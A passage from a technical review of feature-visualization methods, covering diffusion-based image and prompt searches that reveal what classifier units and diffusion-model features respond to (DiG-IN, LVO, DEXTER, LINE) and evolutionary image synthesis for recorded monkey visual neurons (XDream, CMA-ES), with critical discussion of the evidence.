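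One comparison searched for images that raised CLIP's confidence in a class while lowering that of ConvNeXt, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. The search produced waffles for "waffle iron", stone bridges for "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table for "wooden spoon". For "space bar", it produced the words "space bar" against a background of outer space. CLIP seems to give high confidence to images that match parts of a class name even when the object is wrong. Replacing ConvNeXt with another classifier led to the same errors.

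Augustin and colleagues then looked for real images with the same content in LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned images from the web. They found many that confirmed the errors for bridges and spoons, but only a few for "space bar". ConvNeXt also gave high confidence to some real waffle images, so that error was not entirely specific to CLIP. In ImageNet's validation photographs, CLIP labelled 14% of viaducts as steel arch bridges. These errors on real images are the paper's strongest evidence that visible content found by the search affects a classifier, because neither invisible perturbations nor Stable Diffusion's biases can explain them.

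Another search compared an adversarially robust vision transformer with an ordinary one by generating images to raise the robust model's confidence and lower the ordinary model's. The images showed smooth, cartoon-like objects with little texture, and the ordinary model gave them zero confidence. This agrees with earlier findings that robust models rely more on shape.

### A user study of edited photographs

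The DiG-IN paper includes a user study of edited photographs like those DVCE makes, not of visualizations of hidden units. The study used 30 pairs of original and target classes drawn at random from more than 3,000 edits, excluding cases where either method's edit had a confidence below 0.8 for the target class. Thirty unpaid volunteers each judged between 1 and 30 pairs. For each pair, they saw the original photograph, four real photographs of the target class and the two edited versions in random order, without knowing which method had made which.

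| Judgment | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Mainly the class object has changed | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| This version is better overall | 18.1% | 59.5% |

The remaining 22.5% of overall judgments rated the two versions equal. The preference for DiG-IN is large, and blind judging makes it credible despite the small number of images. However, the participants judged only how the images looked. DiG-IN first puts the target class's name in the prompt, so Stable Diffusion can produce many of the expected features before the classifier has any influence.

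In one example from the paper, changing "Walker hound" to "Redbone" in the prompt gave an image that the classifier rated at 0.00 for "Redbone", and the search then raised this to 0.99. To find out which features the classifier uses, the important comparison is between the images before and after the search. The study compared the finished image with one from DVCE, so we can't tell from it whether the features that people recognized are the ones that raised the classifier's confidence.

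### Looking inside the diffusion model itself

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) makes the diffusion model the target. It introduces latent visualization by optimization (LVO), which searches for images that activate units inside a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The problem with noise is reversed, because the target network learned from noisy inputs and LVO optimizes a clean compressed image. LVO can therefore add the right amount of fresh noise to the image before each pass through the network.

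The same unit may respond to different things early and late in denoising, so LVO finds up to three points in the process where the unit is most often among the 20 most active units and makes a separate visualization for each. To make each one, it generates a starting image while amplifying the unit, compresses the image, and improves the compressed version with 100 steps of gradient ascent. Penalties keep the compressed values within the range that the decoder handles well. The search takes about a minute per unit on one high-end graphics processor.

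Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared single channels with features from a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The channels mostly gave unclear images. One channel's image mixed eyes, noses, paws and fur, and the channel's activation reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use. The autoencoder's features gave clearer images, including human figures, roses and cables.

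Visualizing the most interesting feature produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. The training images that activated it most had different subjects but shared this diagonal layout, which was hard to notice without the visualization. The starting images had no consistent diagonal structure, so the search must have introduced the diagonal.

Other results are less certain. Without a starting image, every search in the comparison ended in noise, so the pictures depend heavily on where the search begins. For the human-figure feature, one of the three visualizations was a plain image resembling its starting point. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried each feature with and without the added noise and reported whichever image looked better, which can favor a particular interpretation of that feature. They evaluated the images by eye, and only for one layer of one model.

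The language-based system in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) could provide a check on LVO's interpretation. It answers questions about a diffusion model's activations while an image is forming. It can describe the final image from early denoising steps and identify which components of the model contribute to a visual attribute named in words. If it linked the attribute "diagonal composition" to the same layer, that would support LVO's interpretation without relying on an optimized picture.

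## Searching for text prompts that activate a unit

DiG-IN adjusts Stable Diffusion's text conditioning directly, while other methods search for a text prompt. These methods keep the text-to-image model frozen and look for a prompt whose images strongly activate the unit. If the prompt is made of real words, it also gives a first description of what the unit responds to.

### Learned vectors in the prompt

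A text encoder begins by replacing each word of a prompt with a vector. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, kept some of these vectors fixed and let the search change the others freely. If $\tau(t)$ is the encoded prompt, $z$ the starting noise and $G$ the image model, their method looks for

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_z \bigl[ a\bigl(G(z, \tau(t))\bigr) \bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random starting noise. For a class unit, it maximizes the logarithm of the class probability. The gradient runs from the unit back through the whole image model to the prompt. To keep this affordable, DiffExplainer uses a latent consistency model, a faster relative of the diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps.

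Each update draws new starting noise, because the prompt would otherwise overfit to the noise and stop producing varied images. The fixed words in the prompt can narrow the search, for example toward shapes if the prompt begins with "the shape of".

For the "padlock" unit of an adversarially robust ResNet-50, the images showed a wood pattern but no padlock. DiffExplainer can also check for such cases automatically. It makes ten images that activate both a hidden unit and a class unit, and a segmentation program measures how much of each image the class object fills. If the average is below a threshold, the method labels the hidden unit spurious, meaning it responds to something that merely accompanies the object. Pennisi and colleagues include the class unit because one hidden unit can contribute to several classes. But including it also pushes the search toward images that contain the object,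 so some spurious units could go undetected.

### From vectors to real words

The learned vectors do not correspond to words, so nobody can read the optimized prompt. *DEXTER*, by largely the same group, restricts the search to real words. It relies on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and works as follows:

1. Write a sentence with fixed words and blanks, such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...".
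2. Put one learned vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence. The search changes only this vector.
3. Run BERT, which gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score for each blank, and choose one token per blank.
4. Pass the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion, which makes an image in four steps.
5. Run the image through the target network and read off the activation.
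6. Backpropagate to the learned vector, update it and return to step 3.

Step 3 would normally block the gradient. A tiny change in BERT's scores usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the derivative is zero. DEXTER uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise $g_v$ to the score $l_v$ of each word $v$ and computes

$$s_v = \frac{e^{\,l_v + g_v}}{\sum_w e^{\,l_w + g_w}}.$$

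The forward pass uses only the word with the largest value, while the backward pass uses the derivatives of the smooth values. Suppose the smooth values are 0.5 for "snow", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "sled". Stable Diffusion receives only "snow", but the gradient estimates whether moving the prompt slightly toward "dog" would raise the activation. If so, the update makes BERT more likely to output "dog" next time.

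BERT has 30,522 tokens and Stable Diffusion's text encoder has 49,408, and only some tokens appear in both. A fixed table maps each shared token from BERT's vocabulary to the text encoder's. Any other BERT token produces a vector of zeros, which the search learns to avoid.

The loss is $-a$ for a hidden unit and $-\log p$ for a class unit with probability $p$. On its own, this loss gave the learned vector too weak a gradient. DEXTER therefore remembers a successful word for each blank and adds a term that rewards BERT for predicting it again. Another word replaces the remembered one only if it has a better average score over all its uses so far, so one lucky image is not enough. With several blanks, the classifier assigned 11.8% of the final images to the intended class without the memory and 75.4% with it. Remembering good words requires only activations, not gradients, so much of this improvement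 may come from trial and error. The paper doesn't test the memory without the gradient.

For a class unit, DEXTER also produces a written explanation. It collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class, and GPT-4o mini describes each in a sentence. A second instance of GPT-4o mini uses these descriptions to write a report on the attributes the classifier seems to use, ending with a judgment on whether the class is biased. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

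Limiting the search to words prevents it from passing on invisible perturbations aimed at exact pixels, because only the words carry over to newly generated images.

### Spurious cues and biased classifiers

The main test used 30 ImageNet classes and a robust ResNet-50. Earlier researchers had annotated the five most important hidden units for each class. For 15 classes, all five units were spurious, and for the other 15, all five responded to the object itself. Stable Diffusion made 100 images from each prompt, and the table shows how many the classifier assigned to the intended class.

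| Source of the prompt | Classes with spurious units | Classes with object units |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

DEXTER beat the plain class name by 20 points where the classifier relied on surroundings, but by only 1.5 points elsewhere. We would expect this gap if DEXTER finds cues that the class name leaves out. However, the results varied widely between classes, and the third row tests captions rather than DiffExplainer's learned vectors.

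Datasets with a known bias provide stronger evidence. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For a classifier trained on this dataset, *DEXTER* found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. None of these words names a bird. For "blonde" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few blond people are men, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

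The researchers then used these words to sort the training photographs into groups and retrained the classifiers to do well on every group. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% with ordinary training to 91.3%, compared with 90.4% for the best competing method. On Waterbirds, it rose from 62.6% to 90.5%, compared with 92.4% for the best competing method. Sorting and retraining use the labelled photographs, so the paper's description of DEXTER as needing no data applies only to finding the words.

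The written reports did less well than their ratings suggest. The researchers trained classifiers to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, once with balanced data and once with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. One hundred workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated how well each report identified the presence or absence of gender bias. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5, but the workers knew in advance whether the classifier was biased. For the biased classifier, the report on the younger group discusses skin tone and facial features before mentioning a "slight focus" on men. This may be because the caption instructions ask for a person's ethnicity and age but not gender. A reader who did not already know about the bias could easily have missed it.

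### A language model proposes concepts in rounds

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, dropped the gradient altogether. Like the genetic search of Xiao and Kreiman, their method needs only the unit's activations, so it works with any image model. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each unit:

1. Rank the 1,000 ImageNet class names by how strongly photographs of each class activate the unit. Put the top five and five random names on the scoreboard, and score them again with generated images.
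2. Show the scoreboard to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which proposes a new concept of one to three words.
3. Generate five images of the concept with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. Average the unit's activation over the five images and add this score to the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds, ask the language model for one more concept that summarizes the top three, and score it too. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label.

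| | DiffExplainer | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | Vectors in the prompt | A vector that steers BERT's choice of words | Short concepts |
| Needs gradients from the target network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives a readable prompt | Not in its basic form | Yes | Yes |

For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model's first guesses scored poorly, including "flat surface" at 0.11. In the third round it proposed "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. It then kept proposing things related to weights, without following up on why "pool table" had activated the unit more than "dumbbell". Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck on one kind of content when a unit responds to several.

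LINE was compared with three other labelling methods on six networks. One measure was the probability that a generated image of the named concept activates the unit more than a random photograph does. LINE averaged 0.95, and the next best method averaged 0.84. LINE used the image model SDXL, which also generated the test images, and this could favor LINE. When LINE used FLUX instead, its average was 0.93, so the shared generator explains only a small part of the lead.

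Another comparison used photographs instead of generated images. A separate vision-language model estimated how well each photograph matched a unit's label, and the researchers correlated these estimates with the unit's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for the next best method. Taking the best name from LINE's starting scoreboard gave 0.045. By this measure, the ten rounds added almost nothing, and no method's labels predicted a unit's responses to ordinary photographs well. Joining LINE's top three concepts with "and" raised the correlation to 0.072, which suggests that a single name leaves out part of what many units respond to.

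LINE's images activated hidden units more strongly than DEXTER's on average, but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DiffExplainer's high activations to meaningless artifacts that gradients can exploit. Another possibility is that free vectors can express patterns that a short phrase cannot. We can't determine which explanation is right from activation alone.

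### Features without a common name

Each component of these methods imposes a prior on the result. The language model favors familiar concepts, the vocabulary excludes anything without a word, and the image model turns a word into a complete scene. If a unit responds to a texture or contour with no common name, these methods may therefore label and illustrate the unit with an object that contains that feature.

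In the user study for *DEXTER*, workers compared generated images with photographs in which a heatmap marked the area relevant to a hidden unit, and chose the kind of similarity they saw, if any. DEXTER's images more often matched in meaning or context, while DiffExplainer's more often matched in shape, colour or texture. Workers reported no similarity less often for DEXTER, so the words helped. But the words also seem to have shifted the images away from what the marked area looks like and towards what it depicts.

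DEXTER and LINE also label many of the same units differently. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the two methods as strongly aligned on classes without spurious units. They list 15 units from three such classes, and by a generous count the two labels are related for about eight. For one "jeep" unit, DEXTER gave "truck" and LINE gave "european fire salamander". For a "daisy" unit, the labels were "flower" and "sulphur-crested cockatoo". This cockatoo is white with a yellow crest, and a daisy has white petals around a yellow centre. The unit may respond to white next to yellow, in which case both labels are wrong because they name objects instead of the colour pattern. Showing the unit simple patches of white and yellow would test this.

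LINE's starting vocabulary strongly influences which concept it chooses. The language model proposed the winning concept for only 25% of units on average, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name. When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut the starting list to a tenth of its size, the language model's share rose to as much as 58%, while the score against random photographs fell by at most 0.06. Many units therefore probably have another name that would score almost as well. The language model's instructions include "polka dots" and "rectangle" as examples, which encourages it to consider patterns and shapes. But LINE then asks for "a realistic photo" of the concept, so polka dots are likely to appear on an object.

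In one check on DEXTER's priors, the researchers started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". With the misleading word, 76.8% of the final images were in the intended class, compared with 75.4% without it, so the result does not depend much on the first word. But both searches used the same BERT and Stable Diffusion models, so the test cannot detect biases that these models introduce into both.

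The researchers also checked whether the language model had invented details in the written reports. They added cues from each report to the plain prompt "a picture of a" followed by the class name. The average share of images in the intended class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, with gains in 20 of 30 classes and losses in three. Some of the gain may come from clearer instructions to Stable Diffusion. "Puck" alone scored 0%, and adding ice hockey raised it to 79%, perhaps because the word alone was ambiguous. The gain for "space bar" is more convincing. It rose from 6% to 57% with the cues "grid layouts", "framed artworks" and "black-and-white imagery". A comparison with equally detailed but irrelevant cues would help separate the effect of clearer instructions from that of accurate cues.

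Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested labels on real photographs by having an image editor remove the named object. Removing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activations of the corresponding units to nearly zero. In other photographs the editor left part of the object behind or changed something else, so a person had to check the results. Removing an object also doesn't show whether the unit responds to the object or to its texture, because both disappear together. For example, erasing a cockatoo would also remove its white and yellow, so the activation would fall even if the unit responded only to those colours. To test the label "cockatoo", the editor would have to keep the colours and change the bird into something else.

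## Evolving images with recorded neurons

LINE searches for concepts using only a unit's activations. A search with a living neuron must do the same, because researchers can't backpropagate through a brain. An electrode picks up the neuron's electrical pulses, called spikes, and the number of spikes is the image's only score. These experiments run in a closed loop, in which the responses to one batch of images determine the next batch.

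Connor and colleagues had already used genetic algorithms in closed loops to find shapes that strongly activate neurons in macaque visual cortex. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced XDream, a method that replaced the defined set of shapes with a DeePSim generator. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used it mainly on the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where some neurons respond strongly to faces, bodies or places.

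### One session

Before the first session, surgeons implant an array of fine electrodes. Some electrodes record a single neuron, and others record a multi-unit signal, the combined spikes of several neighbouring neurons. Researchers call either one a site. A session then goes as follows:

1. Map the site's receptive field, the part of the visual field where an image changes its firing. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, flashed a small image at different points on a grid and fitted a bell-shaped surface to the average responses. The peak of this surface is where the later images go.
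2. Create a first batch of codes. Ponce and colleagues used 40 codes for random grey textures, and Rose and colleagues used 30 random codes.
3. Generate an image from each code. Show each image once, for a tenth of a second, while the monkey keeps its eyes on a small dot in return for drops of juice or water.
4. Mix in reference images, such as photographs of faces and places, that stay the same throughout the session.
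5. Score each code by the spikes its image evoked. Ponce and colleagues took the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared and subtracted the rate during the first 60 milliseconds.
6. Use the scores to make a new batch of codes, and return to step 3.

Each batch is called a generation. Ponce and colleagues ran up to 250 generations in one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the dot.

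The reference images help distinguish changes in the synthesized images from changes in the recording. Neurons often respond less as a session goes on (adaptation), and an electrode can start to pick up different cells. Suppose the response to the synthesized images rises from 20 to 50 spikes per second. If the response to the reference images stays at 30, the synthesized images have improved. If the reference response also rises, from 30 to 60, the site has probably just become more responsive to everything.

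### One generation by hand

XDream's genetic algorithm keeps a population of 40 codes with 4,096 entries each. A toy version with four codes of four entries shows how it works:

| Code | Entries | Spikes | Chance of being drawn as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 12 | 44% |
| B | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 25% |
| C | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 6 | 19% |
| D | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 11% |

The first stage is selection. The algorithm computes $q_i$, the number of standard deviations by which each score lies above or below the average. Here the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so A has $q = 1.39$. A softmax turns these values into chances:

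$$p_i = \frac{e^{0.5\, q_i}}{\sum_k e^{0.5\, q_k}}.$$

The factor of 0.5 weakens selection, so code D keeps an 11% chance. This is useful because its low count may have been bad luck.

The best quarter of the codes (10 of the 40 in XDream) pass to the next generation unchanged. In the toy example, that quarter is A. Recombination fills the other places. The algorithm draws two parents for each child, and they contribute entries in a ratio of 75 to 25. If A is the main parent and B supplies the second entry, the child is (1, 2, 2, 1).

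Each entry of the child then has a one-in-four chance of mutating, which changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.75. If the third entry increases by 0.6, the child becomes (1, 2, 2.6, 1). Two more children might be (1.6, 1, 2, 1), from C and A, and (0, 2, 1, 2), from B and D.

The monkey now sees the images for A and the three children. Suppose the first child evokes 15 spikes, while A evokes only 9 this time. A's earlier 12 was partly luck, and showing it again corrects its ranking. We can't tell from the child's score whether the second or the third entry raised the spike count. In the real algorithm, mutation alone changes about a thousand entries of each child, so sorting useful changes from useless ones takes many generations.

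### Tests on network units

Xiao and Kreiman tested this search on network units instead of neurons. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, they ran 500 generations of 20 images, or 10,000 images. The best image in the last generation produced an activation of 72.42, compared with 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs and 40.55 for the best of all 1.4 million.

Searching through photographs is inefficient because the highest activation found grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs. For units in later layers, photographs drawn from ten categories gave clearly worse results than photographs drawn from all of ImageNet. Neuroscientists have often tested neurons with images from a few categories, so the image that seems to activate a neuron most may only be the best of a narrow selection.

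The starting codes made little difference. Runs from ten different random batches ended at activations that varied by less than 10%, although the images differed in detail. Starting from the 20 ImageNet photographs that activated a unit most helped in the later layers, but starting from photographs that ranked in the middle or near the bottom was no better than starting at random. A researcher studying an unfamiliar neuron won't have the top 20 of 1.4 million photographs, so random codes are a sensible choice.

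Xiao and Kreiman imitated a neuron's variability by replacing each activation with a random spike count whose average depended on the activation. They used Poisson noise, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. If a good image evokes 20 spikes on average, the count therefore varies by about 4.5 spikes, or 22%. With this much noise, the evolved images still activated units more strongly than random photographs did in four of the five layers tested, but not in CaffeNet's output layer. When a good image evoked only 5 spikes, the evolved images still activated about half the units more strongly than the best ImageNet photograph did, again except in the output layer.

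Noise also changed which search method worked best. Without noise, two other methods did better than the genetic algorithm in the later layers. One estimated a gradient by trying small changes to the code, and the other was natural evolution strategies, a relative of CMA-ES. With noise, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as either method in every layer, and the gradient method often failed completely.

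### From a population to a cloud of codes

Many later experiments use covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. As *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) describes, it keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over codes instead of a population:

$$z \sim N(m, \sigma^2 C).$$

The mean $m$ is the centre of this cloud, the step size $\sigma$ sets how widely the codes spread around it, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets the cloud's shape. In each generation, the algorithm draws a batch of codes from the cloud, ranks them by their scores and moves $m$ to a weighted average of the best ones. It also adjusts $C$ and $\sigma$, increasing $\sigma$ if the last few moves of the mean went in similar directions and decreasing it if they mostly cancelled out.

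In the toy example, suppose the best code has a weight of 0.8 and the second best a weight of 0.2. The new mean is

$$m = 0.8 \times (1, 0, 2, 1) + 0.2 \times (0, 2, 1, 0) = (0.8,\ 0.4,\ 1.8,\ 0.8),$$

and the next four codes scatter around it. None of the old codes survives. Only the ranking matters, so the new mean would be the same if code A had evoked 30 spikes instead of 12. In the genetic algorithm, the same burst would raise A's chance of becoming a parent from 44% to 51%. *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution* (2025) gives this reliance on ranks as a reason why CMA-ES copes well with noisy scores.

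Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, compared 12 search methods on network units, allowing each 3,000 images. CMA-ES did best, reaching on average 70% of the highest activation any method had found for the unit, compared with 14% for drawing codes at random. In a second test, variants of CMA-ES reached higher activations than XDream's genetic algorithm, by 96% without noise and by 46% with the strongest noise.

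Wang and Ponce then ran CMA-ES and the genetic algorithm on the same sites in two monkeys. At least one algorithm raised the firing rate in 12 of 14 experiments, and in those 12 the final rate was on average 44% higher with CMA-ES. Some of this difference may come from tuning, since they had tuned two CMA-ES settings for the task but took the genetic algorithm's settings from earlier work. Tuning is unlikely to explain all of it, because Xiao and Kreiman had found that XDream's results depended little on its settings.

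Despite the algorithm's name, adapting the covariance matrix $C$ hardly contributed. For a code with 4,096 entries, $C$ contains over eight million distinct variances and covariances, far too many to learn from 3,000 images, so the standard settings change it very slowly. At the end of a run, the variance in the cloud's widest direction was less than 0.02% larger than in its narrowest.

The shrinking steps mattered more. Making a DeePSim code longer mostly raises the contrast of its image, so what the image shows depends mainly on the code's direction. As the codes grew longer during a run, a step of the same size changed their direction less. For example, a sideways step of 50 turns a code of length 100 by 27°, but a code of length 300 by about 9°. The average angle between codes in the same generation fell from 90° to 29°, so the search tried very different images first and small variations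 later.

Some directions in code space have no effect on a neuron's firing, and the search drifts along them at random. Wang and Ponce observed this drift in directions that barely change the image, where it is harmless. The search would presumably also drift along a direction that changes only, say, a corner of the image outside the receptive field, and that drift would be visible. In DGN-AM, decay slowly removes content that doesn't affect the unit. XDream and CMA-ES have no equivalent, so their images may contain more of this content.

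### Images evolved in the inferotemporal cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments at IT sites in six monkeys, and the response to the synthesized images rose significantly in 45 of the experiments. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, while the average change for reference images was between -11 and +9. Changes in the recording therefore can't explain most of the rise.

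In 25 experiments, a site's strongest response to a synthesized image differed significantly from its strongest response to a reference image, and the synthesized image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. The other 21 experiments showed no significant difference. The reference sets contained only 108 or 2,550 images, so other photographs might have produced stronger responses than the evolved images did.

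One neuron, Ri-10, gave an especially clear result. During the session, its response to the synthesized images rose by about 51 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images fell by about 15. The final image showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller round pink or brown region with several dark spots. Runs on other days produced similar images. When the researchers tested the neuron with 2,550 other images two days after the first run, five of the ten that activated it most showed the head and torso of a monkey. The synthesized image could be a crude depiction of a monkey, although the researchers had not set the algorithm to search for one.

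Site Ge-7 was the exception, responding slightly more strongly to a photograph than to the evolved images, by four spikes per second. The photograph showed a person who looked after the animals every day, dressed in a protective mask and gown. The evolved images resembled this person too. Images evolved for other sites contained simpler patterns, such as a black dot on a tan background or a small black square, and those for a site in a region that responds to places contained straight-edged shapes. Many of the images showed no object that a person could name.

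These images probably reflect the neurons and not only the generator. Features that reappear in runs from different starting codes are unlikely to be leftovers from one random search. Repetition alone isn't enough, though, because some images contained a patch of a characteristic shape, always to the right of centre, that also appeared in simulated runs without a neuron. Ponce and colleagues identified it as a fault of the generator. The receptive field provides another check. Neurons in the right half of the brain respond mainly to the left half of the visual field, so Ponce and colleagues suggest covering the right half of some images. One site's evolved face is easiest to see that way.

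Ponce and colleagues also tested the method in a seventh monkey, on neurons with a property they could measure without the generator. Neurons in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, respond to edges or stripes at particular angles, which researchers can measure with striped patterns. The team ran six evolution experiments on V1 sites and analysed the small central area of the images to which each site could respond. The mix of orientations in that area had an average correlation of 0.59 with the site's responses to the striped patterns, compared with 0.01 when the team shuffled the pairings, so the method had recovered the property.

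For IT, where no such ground truth exists, they tested whether the evolved images predicted responses to photographs. They used AlexNet's fc6 features to compare photographs with an evolved image, and recorded the site's responses to the ten most similar, ten of intermediate similarity and the ten least similar. Responses fell as similarity decreased, and the evolved images evoked the strongest responses. Because the photographs did not come from the generator, it could not have added the content that activated the neurons. But the similar photographs shared many features with the evolved image, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

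The researchers also moved, resized and rotated the photographs and the evolved images. A site's ranking of photographs stayed more stable under these changes than its ranking of evolved images. An evolved image is therefore quite specific to the position, size and angle used in the search.

### How complex the images are

Rose and colleagues applied the method with CMA-ES at three levels of the visual system in two monkeys. They recorded near the border of V1 and V2, the first two cortical stages; in V4, an intermediate stage; and in IT. In the table, the first number in each pair is for monkey A and the second is for monkey B.

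| Area | Experiments | Final images beat the first generation | Final images beat the reference images | Generations to reach half the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 29, 35 | 96.6%, 91.4% | 96.6%, 88.6% | 10.5, 12.0 |
| V4 | 28, 30 | 85.7%, 93.3% | 78.6%, 66.7% | 13.7, 14.6 |
| IT | 70, 60 | 71.4%, 83.3% | 61.4%, 55.0% | 17.5, 16.4 |

The search took longer and failed more often at later stages of the visual system. Rose and colleagues attribute the slower progress to neurons that respond to more specific features, and the search also took longer for units in AlexNet's later layers. Some of the failures could instead have occurred because the generator, DeePSim, draws faces poorly, and many IT sites in these monkeys responded strongly to faces.

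By eye, the V1/V2 images mostly contained black and white contours, while the IT images had rounded pink shapes with eye-like spots, or long, body-like curves. To check this impression, Rose and colleagues fed the images to AlexNet and compared the responses of units selected for particular features. Units for black and white stripes responded most to the V1/V2 images, units for curves to the V4 images, and units for body parts to the IT images. Face units also responded most to the IT images, but the difference between areas fell just short of statistical significance in both monkeys.

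Rose and colleagues mainly wanted to know how complex the images were. They described each image as a sum of wave patterns and measured what fraction of the patterns they needed to reproduce it to various degrees of accuracy. A plain image needs few patterns, so it has a low complexity ratio. They used the same generator to make two kinds of comparison image, one by shuffling the entries of the evolved codes and the other by running the search toward a random target, without a neuron.

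| Images | Median complexity ratio |
|---|---|
| Small striped patches used in classic experiments | 0.001 |
| First generation of a session | 0.033 |
| Evolved with neurons | 0.161, 0.162 |
| Search toward a random target | 0.196, 0.204 |
| Evolved with AlexNet units | 0.209 |
| Shuffled codes | 0.224, 0.226 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.489 |

Rose and colleagues conclude that visual neurons respond best to images more complex than the classic patterns but simpler than whole scenes. Comparisons among the generator's images support part of this conclusion. The images evolved using neurons' responses were simpler than those from shuffled codes or an unguided search, so the responses must have kept complexity down. They also had fewer separate parts, with a median of about 51, compared with 60 or more for the comparison images.

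The other comparisons are weaker evidence. Complexity rose from 0.033 during each session, but it rose further without a neuron, so the rise alone doesn't show that the neurons respond to complex images. None of the generator's images came close to the complexity of photographs (0.489), so the gap between evolved images and photographs may reflect the generator's range as well as the neurons' responses.

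The complexity ratio did not differ consistently between brain areas, even though V1 neurons respond to much simpler features than IT neurons. But all the images were about the same size and often larger than the receptive field, so much of the complexity measured for a V1 site could lie in parts of the image that had little influence on its firing. Rose and colleagues accept that their values are upper limits.

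### Where the monkeys looked

In a separate experiment, the same monkeys looked freely at 5,223 photographs for one second each. Rose and colleagues cut out the area each monkey looked at first and compared it with the evolved images, using AlexNet's fc6 features. As a control, they used areas cut from the same positions in other photographs.

The evolved images resembled the areas that the monkeys viewed more than images from shuffled codes did, but the difference was just as large for areas that the monkeys had not viewed. In monkey A, the median similarity to viewed areas was 0.47 for the evolved images and 0.44 for the images from shuffled codes. For unviewed areas, the medians were 0.42 and 0.39. In monkey B, the difference was 0.02 for both kinds of area. Rose and colleagues take the greater resemblance to viewed areas as evidence that the neurons respond to features that matter for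 behavior. By this measure, however, the evolved images look more like photographs in general, with no special resemblance to the areas that the monkeys chose to look at.

Comparing image content gives better support. A network trained to label photographs detected animals more often in areas the monkeys viewed than in control areas, and more often in evolved images than in images from shuffled codes. The monkeys' gaze and the neurons' responses both seem to favor animal-like features. The link is indirect because it depends on the network's labels for blurry synthetic images, which it was not trained on.

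### Limits of a recording session

According to Wang and Ponce, a typical session now lasts 20 to 40 minutes and includes 1,000 to 3,000 image presentations. That is fewer than the number of entries in the code, and far fewer than the 10,000 presentations in Xiao and Kreiman's tests. The last generation may therefore fall well short of the best image the generator could produce. Optimizing through a model fitted to the neuron removes the limit on presentations, but the model can be wrong.

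Each synthesized image usually appears only once per generation, so the highest score in a generation often reflects chance as well as a good image. If five images each evoke 20 spikes on average, the highest of their five counts will typically be about 25. The average of a whole generation is more reliable, as are repeated presentations of the final images. Ponce and colleagues presented each image 10 to 12 times to Ri-10, and images from later generations still evoked stronger responses than early ones.

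Adaptation can bias the comparison between synthesized and reference images. The reference images repeat throughout the session, while most synthesized images are new, so responses to the reference images may decline more. The effect seems small, since in the experiments by Rose and colleagues, median responses to the reference images fell by 2 to 7 spikes per second, while those to the synthesized images rose by 16 to 55.

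A multi-unit signal combines the activity of several neurons, so an image evolved from it can mix features that activate different neurons. Most sites in the study by Rose and colleagues were multi-unit, so some of the measured complexity may come from such mixtures. Ponce and colleagues evolved images to raise the average response of a whole array. In one monkey, only 61% of the individual sites increased their firing, so an image can raise the average without showing what a particular site responds to. The neurons contributing to a signal can also change during a session. In three experiments, Ponce and colleagues had to discard between 15 and 35 generations because the recorded signal or its detection threshold had changed.

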